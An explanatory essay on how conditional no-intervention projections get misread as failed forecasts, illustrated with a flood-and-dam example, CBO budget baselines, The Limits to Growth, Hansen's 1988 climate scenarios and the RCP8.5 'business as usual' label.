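# No-intervention projections misread as failed predictions

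## What a no-intervention projection claims, and what would show it wrong

A no-intervention projection is a calculation of what would happen if nobody acted against a danger. Suppose hydrologists report that the next heavy snowmelt will flood a small town's market square unless somebody builds flood defences. In response, the council builds a dam, and the square stays dry when the snow melts. The local newspaper then cites the dry square as proof that the hydrologists were wrong, although they had projected a flood only if no defences were built.

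The article is mistaken because the hydrologists projected what would happen in the valley without a dam, and a dam was in place by the time the snow melted. The dry square alone doesn't show whether their projection was right. Their model may have exaggerated how fast snow turns into river water, in which case the square would have stayed dry even without the dam.

People have made arguments like the newspaper's about projections of natural resources, the climate and epidemics for half a century. The most familiar concerns Report 9, which a team at Imperial College London published in March 2020. Report 9 projected about half a million deaths in Great Britain if there were no control measures and people did not change their behaviour. People who now estimate the probability of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence often create a related difficulty by not stating what response they assume.

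### Projections, forecasts and scenarios

A projection describes what would happen if stated assumptions held, while a forecast, or prediction, describes what its author expects to happen. The same model can produce both, and the difference is whether the author expects the assumptions to hold.

Climate researchers carefully distinguish projections from predictions because their results depend heavily on how much fuel people will burn. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines a climate forecast as an attempt to estimate how the climate will actually evolve. The IPCC's 2021 *Glossary* defines a projection as a potential future evolution of some quantity that, unlike a prediction, is conditional on assumptions, e.g., about economic and technological developments, "that may or may not be realized".

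A projection's condition is the assumption it depends on. In the valley, the condition is that nobody builds flood defences. A scenario is the whole set of assumptions used to calculate the projection, so the hydrologists' scenario includes a snow depth and a series of spring temperatures as well. The IPCC also requires a scenario to be plausible, and states that scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts. Plausibility is arguably better treated separately, since researchers can run a model on implausible assumptions as easily as on plausible ones, and they often disagree about which are plausible.

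The word "projection" has more than one meaning. At a workshop on pandemic modelling, Marc Baguelin of Imperial College London complained that people lump different products together as "forecasts". In his terms, set out in the workshop report *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, a projection extends the current situation assuming that conditions stay the same, while a scenario assumes some change in them. A projection in Baguelin's sense is therefore also conditional, but the condition need not be "no intervention". If half a city is already staying at home when the modeller makes the projection, the modeller assumes that half the city will continue to do so.

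Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, acknowledge that forecasters also make assumptions, for example about social behaviour or public health policy. They distinguish forecasts from scenario projections by how each handles uncertainty about those assumptions. A forecaster includes that uncertainty in the forecast, so the final probability already allows for it. A scenario modeller sets some assumptions apart, reports what would follow from each, and usually gives no probability that they will come true.

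A projection can easily lose its condition. It becomes a forecast once somebody calls it "most likely", according to the definition of *prediction* that IPBES, the intergovernmental biodiversity panel, took from the IPCC's data centre. That person need not be the projection's author. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which supplies the US Congress with budget estimates, publishes a baseline of revenues and spending under existing policies. A report in Tax Notes calls headlines such as "CBO predicts that the national debt will be paid off by 2008" inaccurate, because CBO had not offered its baseline as a best guess about future policy. By 2008 the debt had grown. The misread projection was favourable in this case, so the problem is not limited to warnings.

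### What a mild outcome is evidence about

Write X for a flooded square. The hydrologists made a claim about P(X | no dam), the probability of a flood given that nobody builds a dam. The town then built one, so the dry spring bears on P(X | dam). The first probability can be high while the second is low, and a forecast mixes the two:

P(X) = P(X | no dam) × P(no dam) + P(X | dam) × P(dam)

Suppose a flood is 90 percent likely without a dam and 2 percent likely with one, and the council is 90 percent likely to build the dam. Then P(X) = 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.108, or about 11 percent. A hydrologist who holds these views can tell the council that a flood is very likely if it does nothing, and tell her sister that there will probably be no flood, without contradicting herself. The 11 percent is an all-things-considered estimate, a probability that accounts for the chance that people respond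 and that the response works.

Runge and colleagues describe the same step for epidemics. Scenario projections can be combined into a proper forecast if together they cover the range of what could happen and each has a probability. Without those probabilities, a reader who wants a forecast has to supply them. When the newspaper read the projection as a forecast, it unknowingly assumed a 100 percent probability that nobody would build a dam.

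A dry square behind a new dam also does not show that the hydrologists were right. An expert who warns of a disaster, sees people respond and then treats the calm as vindication makes the newspaper's error in the other direction. The amount of water that ran into the reservoir would be better evidence. If the dam keeper logged it, the hydrologists can work out whether that water would have reached the square without the dam.

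### Merton's self-defeating prediction

Sociologists have an older idea that looks similar. In 1936 the American sociologist Robert K. Merton published "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", which Econlib's encyclopedia entry *Unintended Consequences* describes as the first and most complete analysis of its subject. Merton counted the self-defeating prediction among the sources of unexpected consequences. This is a public prediction about society that fails because people hear it and change what they do. His example was Karl Marx's prediction that the misery of the masses would increase. Socialist teaching helped to persuade workers to organise and bargain collectively, which slowed the development Marx had predicted. A prediction of the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, does not affect its orbit.

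Merton was writing about forecasts. On his reading, Marx expected misery to grow, and where it did not, the forecast was false, whatever the reason. Had Marx claimed only that misery would grow if workers stayed unorganised, his claim would have gone untested once they formed trade unions. A self-defeating prediction also has to reach the people who defeat it, whereas the condition of a projection can fail for unrelated reasons. For example, an electricity company could have dammed the river without having read the projection.

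A forecast can become wrong because people act on it, a problem that a no-intervention projection avoids. Suppose a council will build a dam if, and only if, the published chance of a flood is above 50 percent. The true chance is 2 percent with the dam and 90 percent without it. Any forecast above 50 percent will be too high, because the council will build the dam, and any forecast of 50 percent or less will be too low, because it won't. A hydrologist therefore can't publish a single number as a forecast that will still be right after the council responds to it. But she can publish a projection that the chance of a flood is 90 percent if nobody builds the dam, which stays right however the council votes.

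### Separating model error from changed assumptions

Since the outcome cannot test the projection by itself, somebody has to run the model again with the inputs that occurred: the dam that the council built and the snow that fell. With the result of this re-run in hand, the gap between outcome and projection divides into two parts:

observed − projected = (observed − re-run) + (re-run − projected)

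The re-run cancels out on the right-hand side, so the equation always holds. The first bracket is model error, which is how far the model misses even with the correct inputs. The second is the effect of changed assumptions, which is how much the model's result changes when the actual inputs replace the assumed ones.

In this example, the square floods when the river passes 4.5 metres on the bridge gauge. The hydrologists projected a peak of 6.0 metres, and the gauge recorded 3.5. The re-run could give very different results, and the table shows two of them.

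| | If the re-run peaks at 3.8 m | If the re-run peaks at 5.6 m |
|---|---|---|
| Whole gap (observed − projected) | 3.5 − 6.0 = −2.5 | 3.5 − 6.0 = −2.5 |
| Model error (observed − re-run) | 3.5 − 3.8 = −0.3 | 3.5 − 5.6 = −2.1 |
| Effect of changed assumptions (re-run − projected) | 3.8 − 6.0 = −2.2 | 5.6 − 6.0 = −0.4 |

If the re-run gives 3.8 metres, the model ran slightly high, and the changed inputs account for nearly all of the gap. If it gives 5.6 metres, the model predicts a flooded square even with the dam included, and model error accounts for most of the gap. The newspaper could not have distinguished between these two cases.

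The dam may not account for the whole effect of changed assumptions, because the snow may also have differed from what the hydrologists assumed. Running the model again with the actual snow but no dam would separate the two effects. If that run peaks at 5.5 metres, lighter snow explains 0.5 of the 2.2 metres in the table's first column and the dam explains the other 1.7. Nobody can observe what the river would have done without the dam, so this run also gives the best available answer to whether the dam saved the square. The square floods at 5.5 metres, and still floods after subtracting 0.3 metres for the model's tendency to run high, so in that case the dam probably did save it.

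Epidemiologists make the same separation. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin et al., 2023) traces the gaps between projections and the course of the pandemic to two distinct factors: how well the scenario assumptions matched reality, and how well the models would have performed if those assumptions had been exactly right. The size of the gap alone therefore doesn't prove a model good or bad. For example, a model that projects the river two metres too high will look excellent in a year when extra snow, which nobody assumed, raises the river by two metres.

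Budget offices routinely do a version of this. CBO does not try to predict new legislation in its baseline. When it later checks an old projection, it first adds the estimated effects of the laws Congress has passed since, and then studies the remaining difference from the actual figures. In *The Accuracy of CBO’s Recent Baseline Projections*, CBO's director, Swagel (2024), told the House Budget Committee that the agency publishes such a review every winter. For the 2019 fiscal year, the adjusted projection of April 2018 was 0.8 percent too high on revenues and 0.1 percent too low on outlays, and CBO put the resulting error in the deficit at $31 billion, about 0.1 percent of gross domestic product. These errors were smaller than average. Past projections of the same kind missed by an average of 5.0 percent on revenues and 2.3 percent on outlays, according to the table in CBO (2019). The same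 table shows that the error in total revenue was small partly because larger errors offset each other, with one category of revenue 20 percent too high in the adjusted projection and another 12 percent too low.

CBO's adjustment is narrower than a full re-run. It replaces the assumed laws with the actual ones but leaves the rest of the projection alone, so if the economy grows faster than CBO expected, the resulting error still counts as CBO's. This seems fair, because CBO only stipulated that the law would stay the same, but offered its view of the economy as its best judgement. Similarly, the hydrologists never claimed that the town would go without a dam, but they did estimate the snow. If they estimated it carelessly, they should not be able to blame the whole error on "changed assumptions".

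A re-run also depends on an accurate record of what happened, and its inputs have to come from somewhere other than the outcome. If nobody measured how much water the dam held back, the hydrologists might estimate it by choosing whatever figure makes the model match the gauge at the bridge. Model error would then be close to zero even if the model were bad.

Model error in the equation above is broader than "error" as the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) uses the word. The OBR, which is legally required to assess its forecasts at least once a year, refers to forecast "differences". Its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) reserves "error" for slips that the office would have corrected before publication had it spotted them. Model error includes such slips, but also everything about rivers that no competent hydrologist could have known.

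### Three questions to ask of any case

Any projection that people call a failure raises three questions: whether its condition held, whether that condition was plausible when it was written, and whether the model was right given the condition.

Whether the condition held is often a matter of degree. "Nobody acts" can mean only that the government does nothing, or it can also mean that residents take no precautions of their own, such as carrying carpets upstairs. Epidemiologists call precautions that people take without orders spontaneous behaviour change. A condition that rules out both kinds of action is much harder for a real population to meet than one that rules out only government action. Sometimes the condition does hold somewhere, and the projection can then be tested. If a second town downstream received the same report, built nothing and stayed dry through a snowmelt as heavy as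 the one in the scenario, the projection for that town was wrong.

Plausibility is harder to judge, because a condition can be unrealistic on purpose. A baseline scenario in climate research leaves out climate policy so that researchers can measure what policy achieves. IPCC (2014) uses a slightly looser definition that includes policies already in force or planned, and adds that baseline scenarios are not meant as predictions. The report in Tax Notes describes the US budget baseline as a neutral starting point for assessing policy options and says it is not "realistic", since tax and spending policies will change.

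Critics can fairly reply that a projection will mislead the people who plan by it if nobody expects its condition to hold. *CBO's Report on Errors in Its Projections*, by the National Taxpayers Union, an advocacy group, makes this case against the US budget baseline. The union wants Congress to adopt a "current policy" baseline that allows for the changes Congress is likely to make, and argues that budget projections would then be much more accurate. They probably would be, as forecasts. But the baseline is meant to measure the cost of Congress's votes, and if it already assumes, for instance, that Congress will renew an expiring tax cut, the renewal appears to cost nothing when the vote comes. Which condition is better depends on whether the reader wants to know what is likely to happen or what a decision would change. Either way, it is fair to judge a projection only by what could have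 been known when it was written. A condition that was reasonable then may be unrealistic fifteen years later, and by then the fault lies with whoever still uses the projection as a forecast.

The model has to be tested separately, either by re-running it or by comparing its projection with what happened in places where the condition held, and it can fail that test even if everybody has misread the projection. The hydrologists whose re-run peaked at 5.6 metres can fairly complain that the newspaper ignored the words "unless somebody builds flood defences". But their model puts the river two metres too high, and the council should know that before it pays for a second dam.

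## 1972 to 1998: The Limits to Growth and James Hansen's climate scenarios

In 1970 the Club of Rome, a private association concerned with the world's long-term problems, commissioned a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study what continued growth would lead to. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens reported the results in *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which has sold 12 million copies according to the environmental website Resilience (2022). Many people wrongly remember the book as predicting that the world would run out of oil and gold before the end of the twentieth century.

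### The standard run and the table of resource lifetimes

The team built a computer model of five quantities that affect one another: population, food production, industrial output, pollution and the stock of non-renewable resources. More people need more food, for instance, and growing it takes capital, which uses up resources. The team assumed, in what they called the standard run, no major change in the physical, economic or social relationships that had governed the world's development until then. In this run, population and industry grow until resources become scarce and expensive, and then both fall steeply. Readers came to call it "business-as-usual", as Pacific Standard's *The Fallacy of Endless Economic Growth* notes. The disruption begins in the first half of the twenty-first century, so prosperity in 1990 does not contradict the run.

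*The Limits to Growth* then tested which changes to the assumptions would prevent the collapse. Holding the population constant from 1975 was not enough, because industry grew faster and used up the resources anyway. The model became stable when industrial capital also stopped growing, resource use and pollution per unit of output fell to a quarter, and spending shifted towards food and services. In a more gradual version, couples wanted two children and had perfect birth control. If society waited until 2000 to adopt those policies, it used as many resources in those 25 years as it would have used in 125 years if it had acted in 1975. *The Limits to Growth* said that nobody could foretell which limit the world would reach first, because there were "many conceivable, unpredictable human responses".

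The dates that critics quote come from a separate table, which shows how long the known reserves of each resource would last. Suppose reserves would last *s* years if consumption stayed constant, but consumption grows at a rate *r* per year. By year *T* the world has used (e^(rT) − 1)/r times the current annual amount. Setting this equal to *s* gives the lifetime:

T = ln(1 + rs) / r

*The Limits to Growth* calculated that known petroleum reserves would last 31 years at constant consumption, or 20 years if consumption grew by 3.9 percent a year. It repeated the calculation with five times the known reserves, in case people found more.

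| Resource | Assumed growth in consumption | Years, constant consumption | Years, growing consumption | Years, growing consumption and five times the reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 4.1% a year | 11 | 9 | 29 |
| Petroleum | 3.9% a year | 31 | 20 | 50 |
| Chromium | 2.6% a year | 420 | 95 | 154 |

The table does not describe the standard run, which assumes enough resources for 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. The table was meant to show how little a larger stock helps when consumption grows exponentially. *The Limits to Growth* makes the same point with a simulation of chromium, in which rising costs gradually discourage use. Doubling the reserves from 400 to 800 years' worth at constant consumption extended the period of affordable use from 125 years to only 145.

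In 1989 Ronald Bailey wrote in Forbes that *The Limits to Growth* had predicted that, at 1972 rates of growth, the world would run out of gold by 1981 and petroleum by 1992. Those years are 1972 plus the nine and twenty years in the table. Bailey mentioned the growth assumption but left out the assumption that nobody would find more gold or oil. The table's column for reserves five times as large gives 2001 for gold and 2022 for petroleum. In December 1997 The Economist reported that the world had used 600 billion barrels of oil between 1970 and 1990, so by the Club of Rome's figures it should have overdrawn its reserves by 50 billion. In fact, 900 billion barrels of known reserves remained. The magazine had treated a count of the oil that companies had already found as a claim about all the oil there was.

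Reserves were never likely to stay fixed, since mining companies look for more ore when they run short. The growth rates also turned out to be too high. At 3.9 percent a year, oil consumption would have risen about sevenfold by 2022, but it roughly doubled. The table was therefore a poor basis for decisions such as when to sell a gold mine, even though *The Limits to Growth* stated its assumptions.

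*The Limits to Growth* also made bolder claims, which it can fairly be judged on. It said that most of the important non-renewable resources would be "extremely costly" in a hundred years, whatever people discovered or invented, as long as demand kept growing exponentially. That claim can't be checked until 2072. It also mentioned "the 7 billion people expected by the year 2000", when the actual population was about 6.1 billion.

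In 2008 Graham Turner, of Australia's national science agency, compared the model's runs with data for 1970 to 2000. The data followed the standard run more closely than a run with better technology or one with deliberate limits on growth. In 2021 Gaya Herrington compared later data with four runs from an updated model. The closest matches were a run with twice the resources, which still ends in collapse, and a run with very rapid technological progress, which ends in a milder decline. The runs diverge only after about 2020, so it was too early to distinguish them using the data. Turner's match covers decades in which population and industry were growing in both the model and the world, so it is evidence that the model gets the growth roughly right, but little evidence about whether a collapse will follow.

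### Hansen's three scenarios

Enough time has passed to test James Hansen's climate scenarios more thoroughly. In June 1988 Hansen, the director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, told a US Senate committee that the greenhouse effect was already changing the climate. He showed results from a climate model that he and his colleagues had run under three scenarios. Hansen, Fung and colleagues (1988) published the details in *Global climate changes as forecast by Goddard Institute for Space Studies three-dimensional model*, a title that unhelpfully calls the results a forecast.

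The scenarios differ in their radiative forcing, which is the change that greenhouse gases or other factors cause in the balance between the energy the Earth receives from the sun and the energy it sends back into space. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 watts per square metre. A climate model calculates the warming from a given path of forcing. A projection can therefore be too warm because the modeller assumed too much forcing, because the model warms too much in response, or both.

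In Scenario A, emissions grow by about 1.5 percent a year and forcing grows exponentially. In Scenario B, emissions stay roughly constant and forcing rises in a nearly straight line. Scenario C has drastic cuts by 2000, after which forcing hardly changes. B and C also include a large volcanic eruption in 1995, according to RealClimate (2007), a blog by climate scientists.

Hansen's team wrote that scenario B was "perhaps the most plausible of the three", and that A "must eventually be on the high side of reality" because resources are finite. In testimony in 1987, Hansen had also chosen B when pressed, although he guessed that the world was on a course somewhere between A and B. But he described A to the Senate as "business as usual" in *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change* (1988). He apparently meant that emissions would keep growing as before, but a senator could easily have thought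 he meant that A was the most likely future. In the same testimony, he used B for his maps of future temperatures.

Steve McIntyre, a prominent critic of climate research, examined these statements in *Hansen Scenarios A and B* (2008), a post on his blog Climate Audit. He observed that the inconsistency had given both Hansen's supporters and his critics arguments to use. Hansen's published paper added to the confusion by showing only Scenario A in one of its graphs for 2030 to 2050.

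McIntyre also worked out how much of the forcing in each scenario comes from each gas, which the original paper did not show clearly. In Scenario A, most of the growth comes from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans. Climate Audit's *Hansen 1988* (2008) estimates that their contribution to the greenhouse effect becomes nearly double that of carbon dioxide. Forcing from CFCs is proportional to their concentration, so it grows exponentially when the concentration does, whereas forcing from carbon dioxide increases with the logarithm of its concentration and so grows at a steady rate under the same conditions. Hansen's team also doubled the contribution of the two main CFCs to allow for less common ones, a choice McIntyre considered aggressive.

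He concluded that scenario A was an implausible upper limit, that scenario C was an equally implausible lower limit, and that nobody should judge Hansen on A. He thought a clearer graph might have prevented much of the later controversy.

### Michaels's testimony

In July 1998 Patrick Michaels, a climatologist at the University of Virginia, testified before the House Committee on Small Business against the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions. He told the committee that Hansen's model had "predicted" a rise of 0.45°C between 1988 and 1997, while surface thermometers showed 0.11°C. In the text published by the Cato Institute, the libertarian think tank where he was a senior fellow, he called the forecast "an astounding failure".

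The 0.45°C came from Scenario A. Michaels's written testimony doesn't mention that there were two other scenarios, B and C, and his chart left them out. Without them, the committee could not have known that the projection depended on how fast emissions grew. Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts arguments against mainstream climate research, showed the omission by placing his chart beside Hansen's original. The comparison later appeared in Michael Crichton's novel *State of Fear*, in which a scientist claims that Hansen overestimated warming by 300 percent. Michaels's figures give about that number, since 0.45 is roughly four times 0.11.

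Michaels considered whether the warming had been smaller because sulphate pollution had cooled the planet, because the models were too sensitive to greenhouse gases, or because the gases had increased more slowly than modellers assumed. He rejected the first and accepted the other two. He argued correctly that slower growth in greenhouse gases is a good reason to expect less warming in future. But he had just presented the whole gap between 0.45°C and 0.11°C to the committee as evidence that the model had failed. If the gases grew more slowly than Scenario A assumed, part of that gap came from the scenario's assumptions and not from an error in the model.

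Michaels later defended the chart by pointing out that Hansen himself had called Scenario A "business as usual", and that in 1998 no worldwide treaty limited carbon dioxide. Hansen's label gives this defence some force, but the Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in 1987 to protect the ozone layer, did limit CFCs. Countries cut their production of these gases during the decade Michaels was examining. According to Skeptical Science's *What do we learn from James Hansen's 1988 prediction?*, actual forcing between 1988 and 1998 was very close to Scenario C, mainly because of these cuts. Michaels had removed that scenario from the chart and kept Scenario A, which was the furthest from what happened.

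A decade is also a short time in which to test a climate model, because natural variation can hide or exaggerate the warming.

### Seventeen old projections

By 2017 the record was much longer. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, searched for early papers that projected both future temperatures and future carbon dioxide. They found 14 projections in 11 papers, including Hansen's three, and added one from each of the first three IPCC reports. They compared each projection with five temperature records, from its publication until 2017 or the end of the projection.

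They first compared projected and observed rates of warming over time. They counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the two rates included zero. Ten of the 17 projections were consistent. Four had too much warming, including Hansen's scenarios A and B, and three had too little, including his scenario C.

The second comparison corrected for forcing. Re-running 17 old models would have been difficult, so the researchers calculated how much warming each projection had per unit of forcing, did the same for the real world, and compared the two. They expressed the result as an "implied transient climate response":

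implied TCR = F₂ₓ × ΔT / ΔF

Here ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in forcing from human activity, and F₂ₓ is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, 3.7 watts per square metre. If a modeller assumes twice the actual forcing and the model produces twice the actual warming, the errors cancel and the projection passes.

Fourteen of the 17 projections passed after the correction, but J. Murray Mitchell's from 1970, which had matched the observed temperatures, now failed. Like several others of its time, Mitchell's model warmed too much in response to forcing, probably because it ignored the heat that the oceans absorb. He had also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, and before the correction the missing forcing had offset the excess warming. The average skill score across all the projections was 0.69 both before and after the correction, on a scale where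 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no warming.

Hansen's scenarios changed more than most:

| | Warming compared with observations | Growth in forcing compared with observations | Skill on temperature alone | Skill after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | Too warm | 97% faster | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Scenario B | About 54% too warm | 27% faster | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Scenario C | Too cool | Roughly constant after 2000 | 0.66 | 0.28 |

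Scenarios A and B passed after the correction, but C failed. All three came from the same model, so the difference can't be due to its physics. The method assumes that warming is proportional to forcing, which works reasonably well if forcing rises steadily. In Scenario C, forcing stops rising in 2000, but the oceans are still responding to earlier increases, so the planet keeps warming. Dividing that warming by a very small change in forcing makes the model look much too sensitive. RealClimate (2019) acknowledged that the correction "does not work well" for C.

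Scenario A has the opposite problem. When forcing rises very quickly, temperature lags further behind, so a model that is too sensitive can appear about right. A's improvement from 0.38 to 0.81 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Scenario B is a better test because its forcing grew only moderately faster than actual forcing, and Hansen considered it the most plausible scenario.

Gavin Schmidt, one of the study's four authors, works at the institute that built Hansen's model, so critics may want to check the result using the code and data the team published. The IPCC used the comparison in its most recent full assessment, in the figure *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*.

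### What the Montreal Protocol explains, and the error that remains

Carbon dioxide concentrations in Scenarios A and B were close to those that occurred. The excess forcing in B came mainly from methane and from halocarbons, which include CFCs. The Montreal Protocol can explain only the halocarbon part. Methane levelled off for other reasons. Michaels cited research from 1998 which suggested that natural chemical reactions were removing it about as fast as it entered the air. The treaty could account for much more of the excess in Scenario A, where CFCs dominate the growth in forcing. But nobody knows how fast CFC use would have grown without the treaty, and McIntyre declined to say how much of the difference was due to it.

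The governments that signed the Montreal Protocol were trying to save the ozone layer, and the smaller greenhouse effect was a side benefit. Scenario A's condition therefore failed for a largely unrelated reason, not because governments acted on its warning. The equivalent in the flood example would be an electricity company damming the river to generate power.

Gavin Schmidt (2026), in *Scenarios, schmenarios…*, lists the Montreal Protocol among the human actions since 1984 that nobody could easily have predicted. Hansen's scenarios branch off from the historical record in that year. This is a fair defence of scenarios designed in the mid-1980s, but it is less convincing for the testimony of June 1988, because governments had signed the treaty nine months earlier. The original version required them only to halve CFC production, and they agreed to end it later. Even so, a scenario with rapidly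 growing CFC emissions no longer described business as usual well, in either sense of the phrase.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of the model's own error in Scenario B. The scenario projected 54% more warming than was observed, but it also assumed 27% more forcing than occurred. If warming is proportional to forcing, the model would have projected about 21% too much warming with the actual forcing. The assumed forcing therefore accounts for about 33 of the 54 percentage points of excess warming, and the model for the other 21. McIntyre suggested in 2008 that NASA rerun the 1988 model with the observed gases, and a proper rerun would give a better estimate than this calculation.

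Part of the 21 points comes from the way researchers measure temperature. The model's figures are for air temperature everywhere, while the observations use water temperature over the oceans, and water warms more slowly than the air above it. Hausfather and colleagues put the effect at about 7 percent. Most of the rest is probably due to the model's climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. Hansen's model had a sensitivity of 4.2°C, and today's central estimate is about 3°C. The effect over thirty years is smaller than those numbers suggest, since the oceans delay much of the warming.

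Cook, writing for Skeptical Science, calls the high sensitivity the main reason Hansen's projections were too warm, whereas Hausfather's team attributes much of the excess to forcing. Their answers depend partly on how much forcing they think occurred. Skeptical Science used an estimate that put Scenario B's forcing only about 16 percent too high, so it attributes more of the excess warming to the model. The largest uncertainty in these estimates is the effect of aerosols, the small particles that cool the planet. The 21 points are well within the uncertainty of the comparison, which is why Scenario B passed the corrected test, but they are the best available guess at how much too warm Hansen's model ran.

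McIntyre argued that if it is unfair to judge Hansen on Scenario A, then scientists should be cautious about publicising results from the high-emissions scenarios of their own day. He was referring to a scenario called A2, but the same issue soon arose with its successor, RCP8.5.

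## 2007 to 2020: how RCP8.5 came to be called "business as usual"

RCP8.5 is a scenario in which the world has no climate policy and annual greenhouse gas emissions triple between 2000 and 2100. RCP stands for Representative Concentration Pathway, and 8.5 is the radiative forcing in 2100, in watts per square metre. In its 2013 report, the IPCC gave a best estimate of 4.3°C of warming for this scenario by the last two decades of the century, according to McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*. Energy researchers chose RCP8.5 as an extreme case, but within a few years many scientists and journalists were describing it as the future the world was heading for.

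### How researchers built the four pathways

For earlier IPCC scenarios, modellers first made assumptions about population, economic growth and technology, then worked out the resulting emissions and passed them to climate modellers. The IPCC's next report was due in 2013 and climate modellers needed their inputs by 2010, which left no time to develop new social and economic assumptions first. *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario* (Hausfather, 2019) explains that the researchers therefore started from the forcing. Its author, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, later led the comparison of seventeen old projections.

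In 2007, after a review of 324 published scenarios, researchers settled on four levels of forcing that covered nearly the whole range: 2.6, 4.5, 6.0 and 8.5 watts per square metre. They wanted levels far enough apart for climate models to give clearly different results, and an even number of them, so that there would be no middle level to mistake for the best guess. For each level, a team of energy modellers took a published scenario that came close to it, updated it, and supplied figures for greenhouse gases, air pollutants and land use. Climate modellers could start work with these figures while other researchers worked out which kinds of society could produce each level of forcing. That second task took about five years longer than planned, and its results, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, came out only in 2017.

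Climate modellers could manage without the stories, because a climate model responds to the gases in the air regardless of why people emitted them. Gavin Schmidt writes that modellers basically needed a low, a middle and a high case. A very high case is useful to them even if it is unlikely, because strong warming stands out more clearly from natural variation. Ice-sheet modellers, for example, used RCP2.6 and RCP8.5 to bracket the possibilities, which didn't require an opinion on how much coal people would burn.

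### What RCP8.5 assumes

Energy modellers at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria built RCP8.5 on a scenario from 2007 (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011, *RCP 8.5*). That scenario was a revision of A2, the one McIntyre had in mind. The main assumptions in RCP8.5 were therefore older than the decision to have a pathway at 8.5.

In this scenario the world has 12 billion people in 2100, and average income is only about $20,000 a year in 2005 dollars. Energy use per dollar of output falls by 0.5 percent a year, half the rate of 1940 to 2000. By 2100, people use about 65 percent more energy per dollar than they would at the historical rate. Total energy demand nearly triples, and coal use grows almost tenfold.

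RCP8.5 is a no-intervention scenario only for the climate. Riahi and colleagues left out climate policy but assumed that governments would carry out all their existing and planned air pollution laws and tighten them as people grew richer. In the scenario, global sulphur dioxide emissions fall by a quarter between 2000 and 2030 while carbon dioxide emissions keep rising.

RCP8.5's forcing was near the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios published at the time. That rank doesn't mean RCP8.5 had a 10 percent chance of coming true, since modellers publish scenarios to explore possibilities and don't draw them at random from possible futures. Detlef van Vuuren and his colleagues, who described all four pathways in 2011, called RCP8.5 a "very high baseline" and wrote that "no likelihood or preference is attached" to any of them, as Hausfather reports. They also warned readers not to treat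 the pathways as forecasts.

The difference in damage between RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 is only partly due to climate policy, because different teams built the two pathways with different assumptions about population, income and technology. Richard Moss and other designers of the scheme said in 2010 that RCP8.5 could not serve as the no-policy reference for the other three. Riahi and colleagues made a fairer comparison by keeping their own assumptions about society and adding limits on forcing. Emissions in RCP8.5 total about 7,300 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over the century. Keeping forcing below 6 watts per square metre meant avoiding about 40 percent of that, and keeping it below 2.6 meant avoiding 87 percent.

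### Two meanings of "business as usual"

Riahi and colleagues used the label in their 2011 paper, concluding that RCP8.5 was, compared with other published scenarios, "a high-emission business as usual scenario". Energy modellers call any scenario without new climate policy business as usual, so there can be dozens at once, and RCP8.5 was among those with the highest emissions. Riahi later told Hausfather that he wished he had been "clearer with what I meant by business as usual".

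Other people use the phrase to mean the most likely future. *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (Pielke and Ritchie, 2021) defines a business-as-usual scenario as the most likely future if nobody acts to change it. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, and Justin Ritchie, an energy researcher, have both long criticised RCP8.5. Their definition has a history in the IPCC, whose first report, in 1990, included a single business-as-usual scenario with a forcing of 10 watts per square metre in 2100.

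By 2000 the IPCC's scenario writers had turned against the idea of a single best guess or business-as-usual scenario, which they called "neither desirable nor possible". They published a new family of scenarios without probabilities. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider had argued for including them. He thought policy analysts needed probabilities and would have to guess them if the scenario writers supplied none, and the experience with RCP8.5 suggests he was right.

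Readers came to treat RCP8.5 as "business as usual" in two steps. First, they took it as what would happen without climate policy, though it was only one of many possible outcomes. This was an easy mistake to make because the modelling teams behind the other three pathways had all included some climate policy. Many no-policy scenarios reached a forcing of around 6 watts per square metre, but the model run used for RCP6.0 included climate policy. Then readers dropped the words "without climate policy" and treated RCP8.5 as the course the world was on.

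Even the first step considerably overstated the chances of RCP8.5. Hausfather cites a survey, then unpublished, in which energy experts gave RCP8.5 a 5 percent chance among the possible no-policy futures. In the notation of the flood example, that is P(X | no policy), where X is emissions as high as RCP8.5. If there was an even chance that the world would have no climate policy, and strong policy rules out such emissions, the overall estimate was 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5 percent. The economist William Nordhaus and his co-authors gave a higher estimate, a 35 percent chance that the world would exceed RCP8.5 by 2100, but that still made exceeding it less likely than not.

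### How the label spread

*Risky Business*, a 2014 report on the costs of climate change to the American economy, is an early example. According to Heins in *Climate Cooking*, the report called RCP8.5 "the closest to a business-as-usual trajectory" and centred its economic analysis on it. The report also suggested that policy could move the world from one pathway to another, a comparison that Moss had ruled out.

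A surge of alarming studies appeared before the Paris climate conference of December 2015. *A closer look at scenario RCP8.5* (Kummer, 2015) noted that many of them relied on RCP8.5, which it described as "a useful worst-case scenario, but not 'business as usual'". *Manufacturing climate nightmares* (Fabius Maximus, 2015), published a month earlier, quoted the UK Met Office as saying that the pathways were "not being explicitly designed as business as usual". Anyone who looked could find this correction, but it came mostly from blogs hostile to mainstream climate research, and many climate scientists probably didn't read or trust those blogs.

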